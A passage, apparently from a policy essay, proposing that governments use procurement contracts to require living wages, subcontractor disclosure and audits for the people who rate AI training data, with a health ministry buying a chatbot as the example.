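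Such an agreement needs buyers willing to sign, and developers have faced nothing comparable to the public reaction after Rana Plaza. Governments could begin with their own purchasing. GIZ suggests pilot contracts that require a living wage, a list of subcontractors and independent audits. A health ministry buying a chatbot could ask for the completed form as part of each bid and send experts to recheck a sample of the medical ratings. The ministry could use both halves of the form, because it would be responsible for raters' pay under the contract and for the advice patients received.
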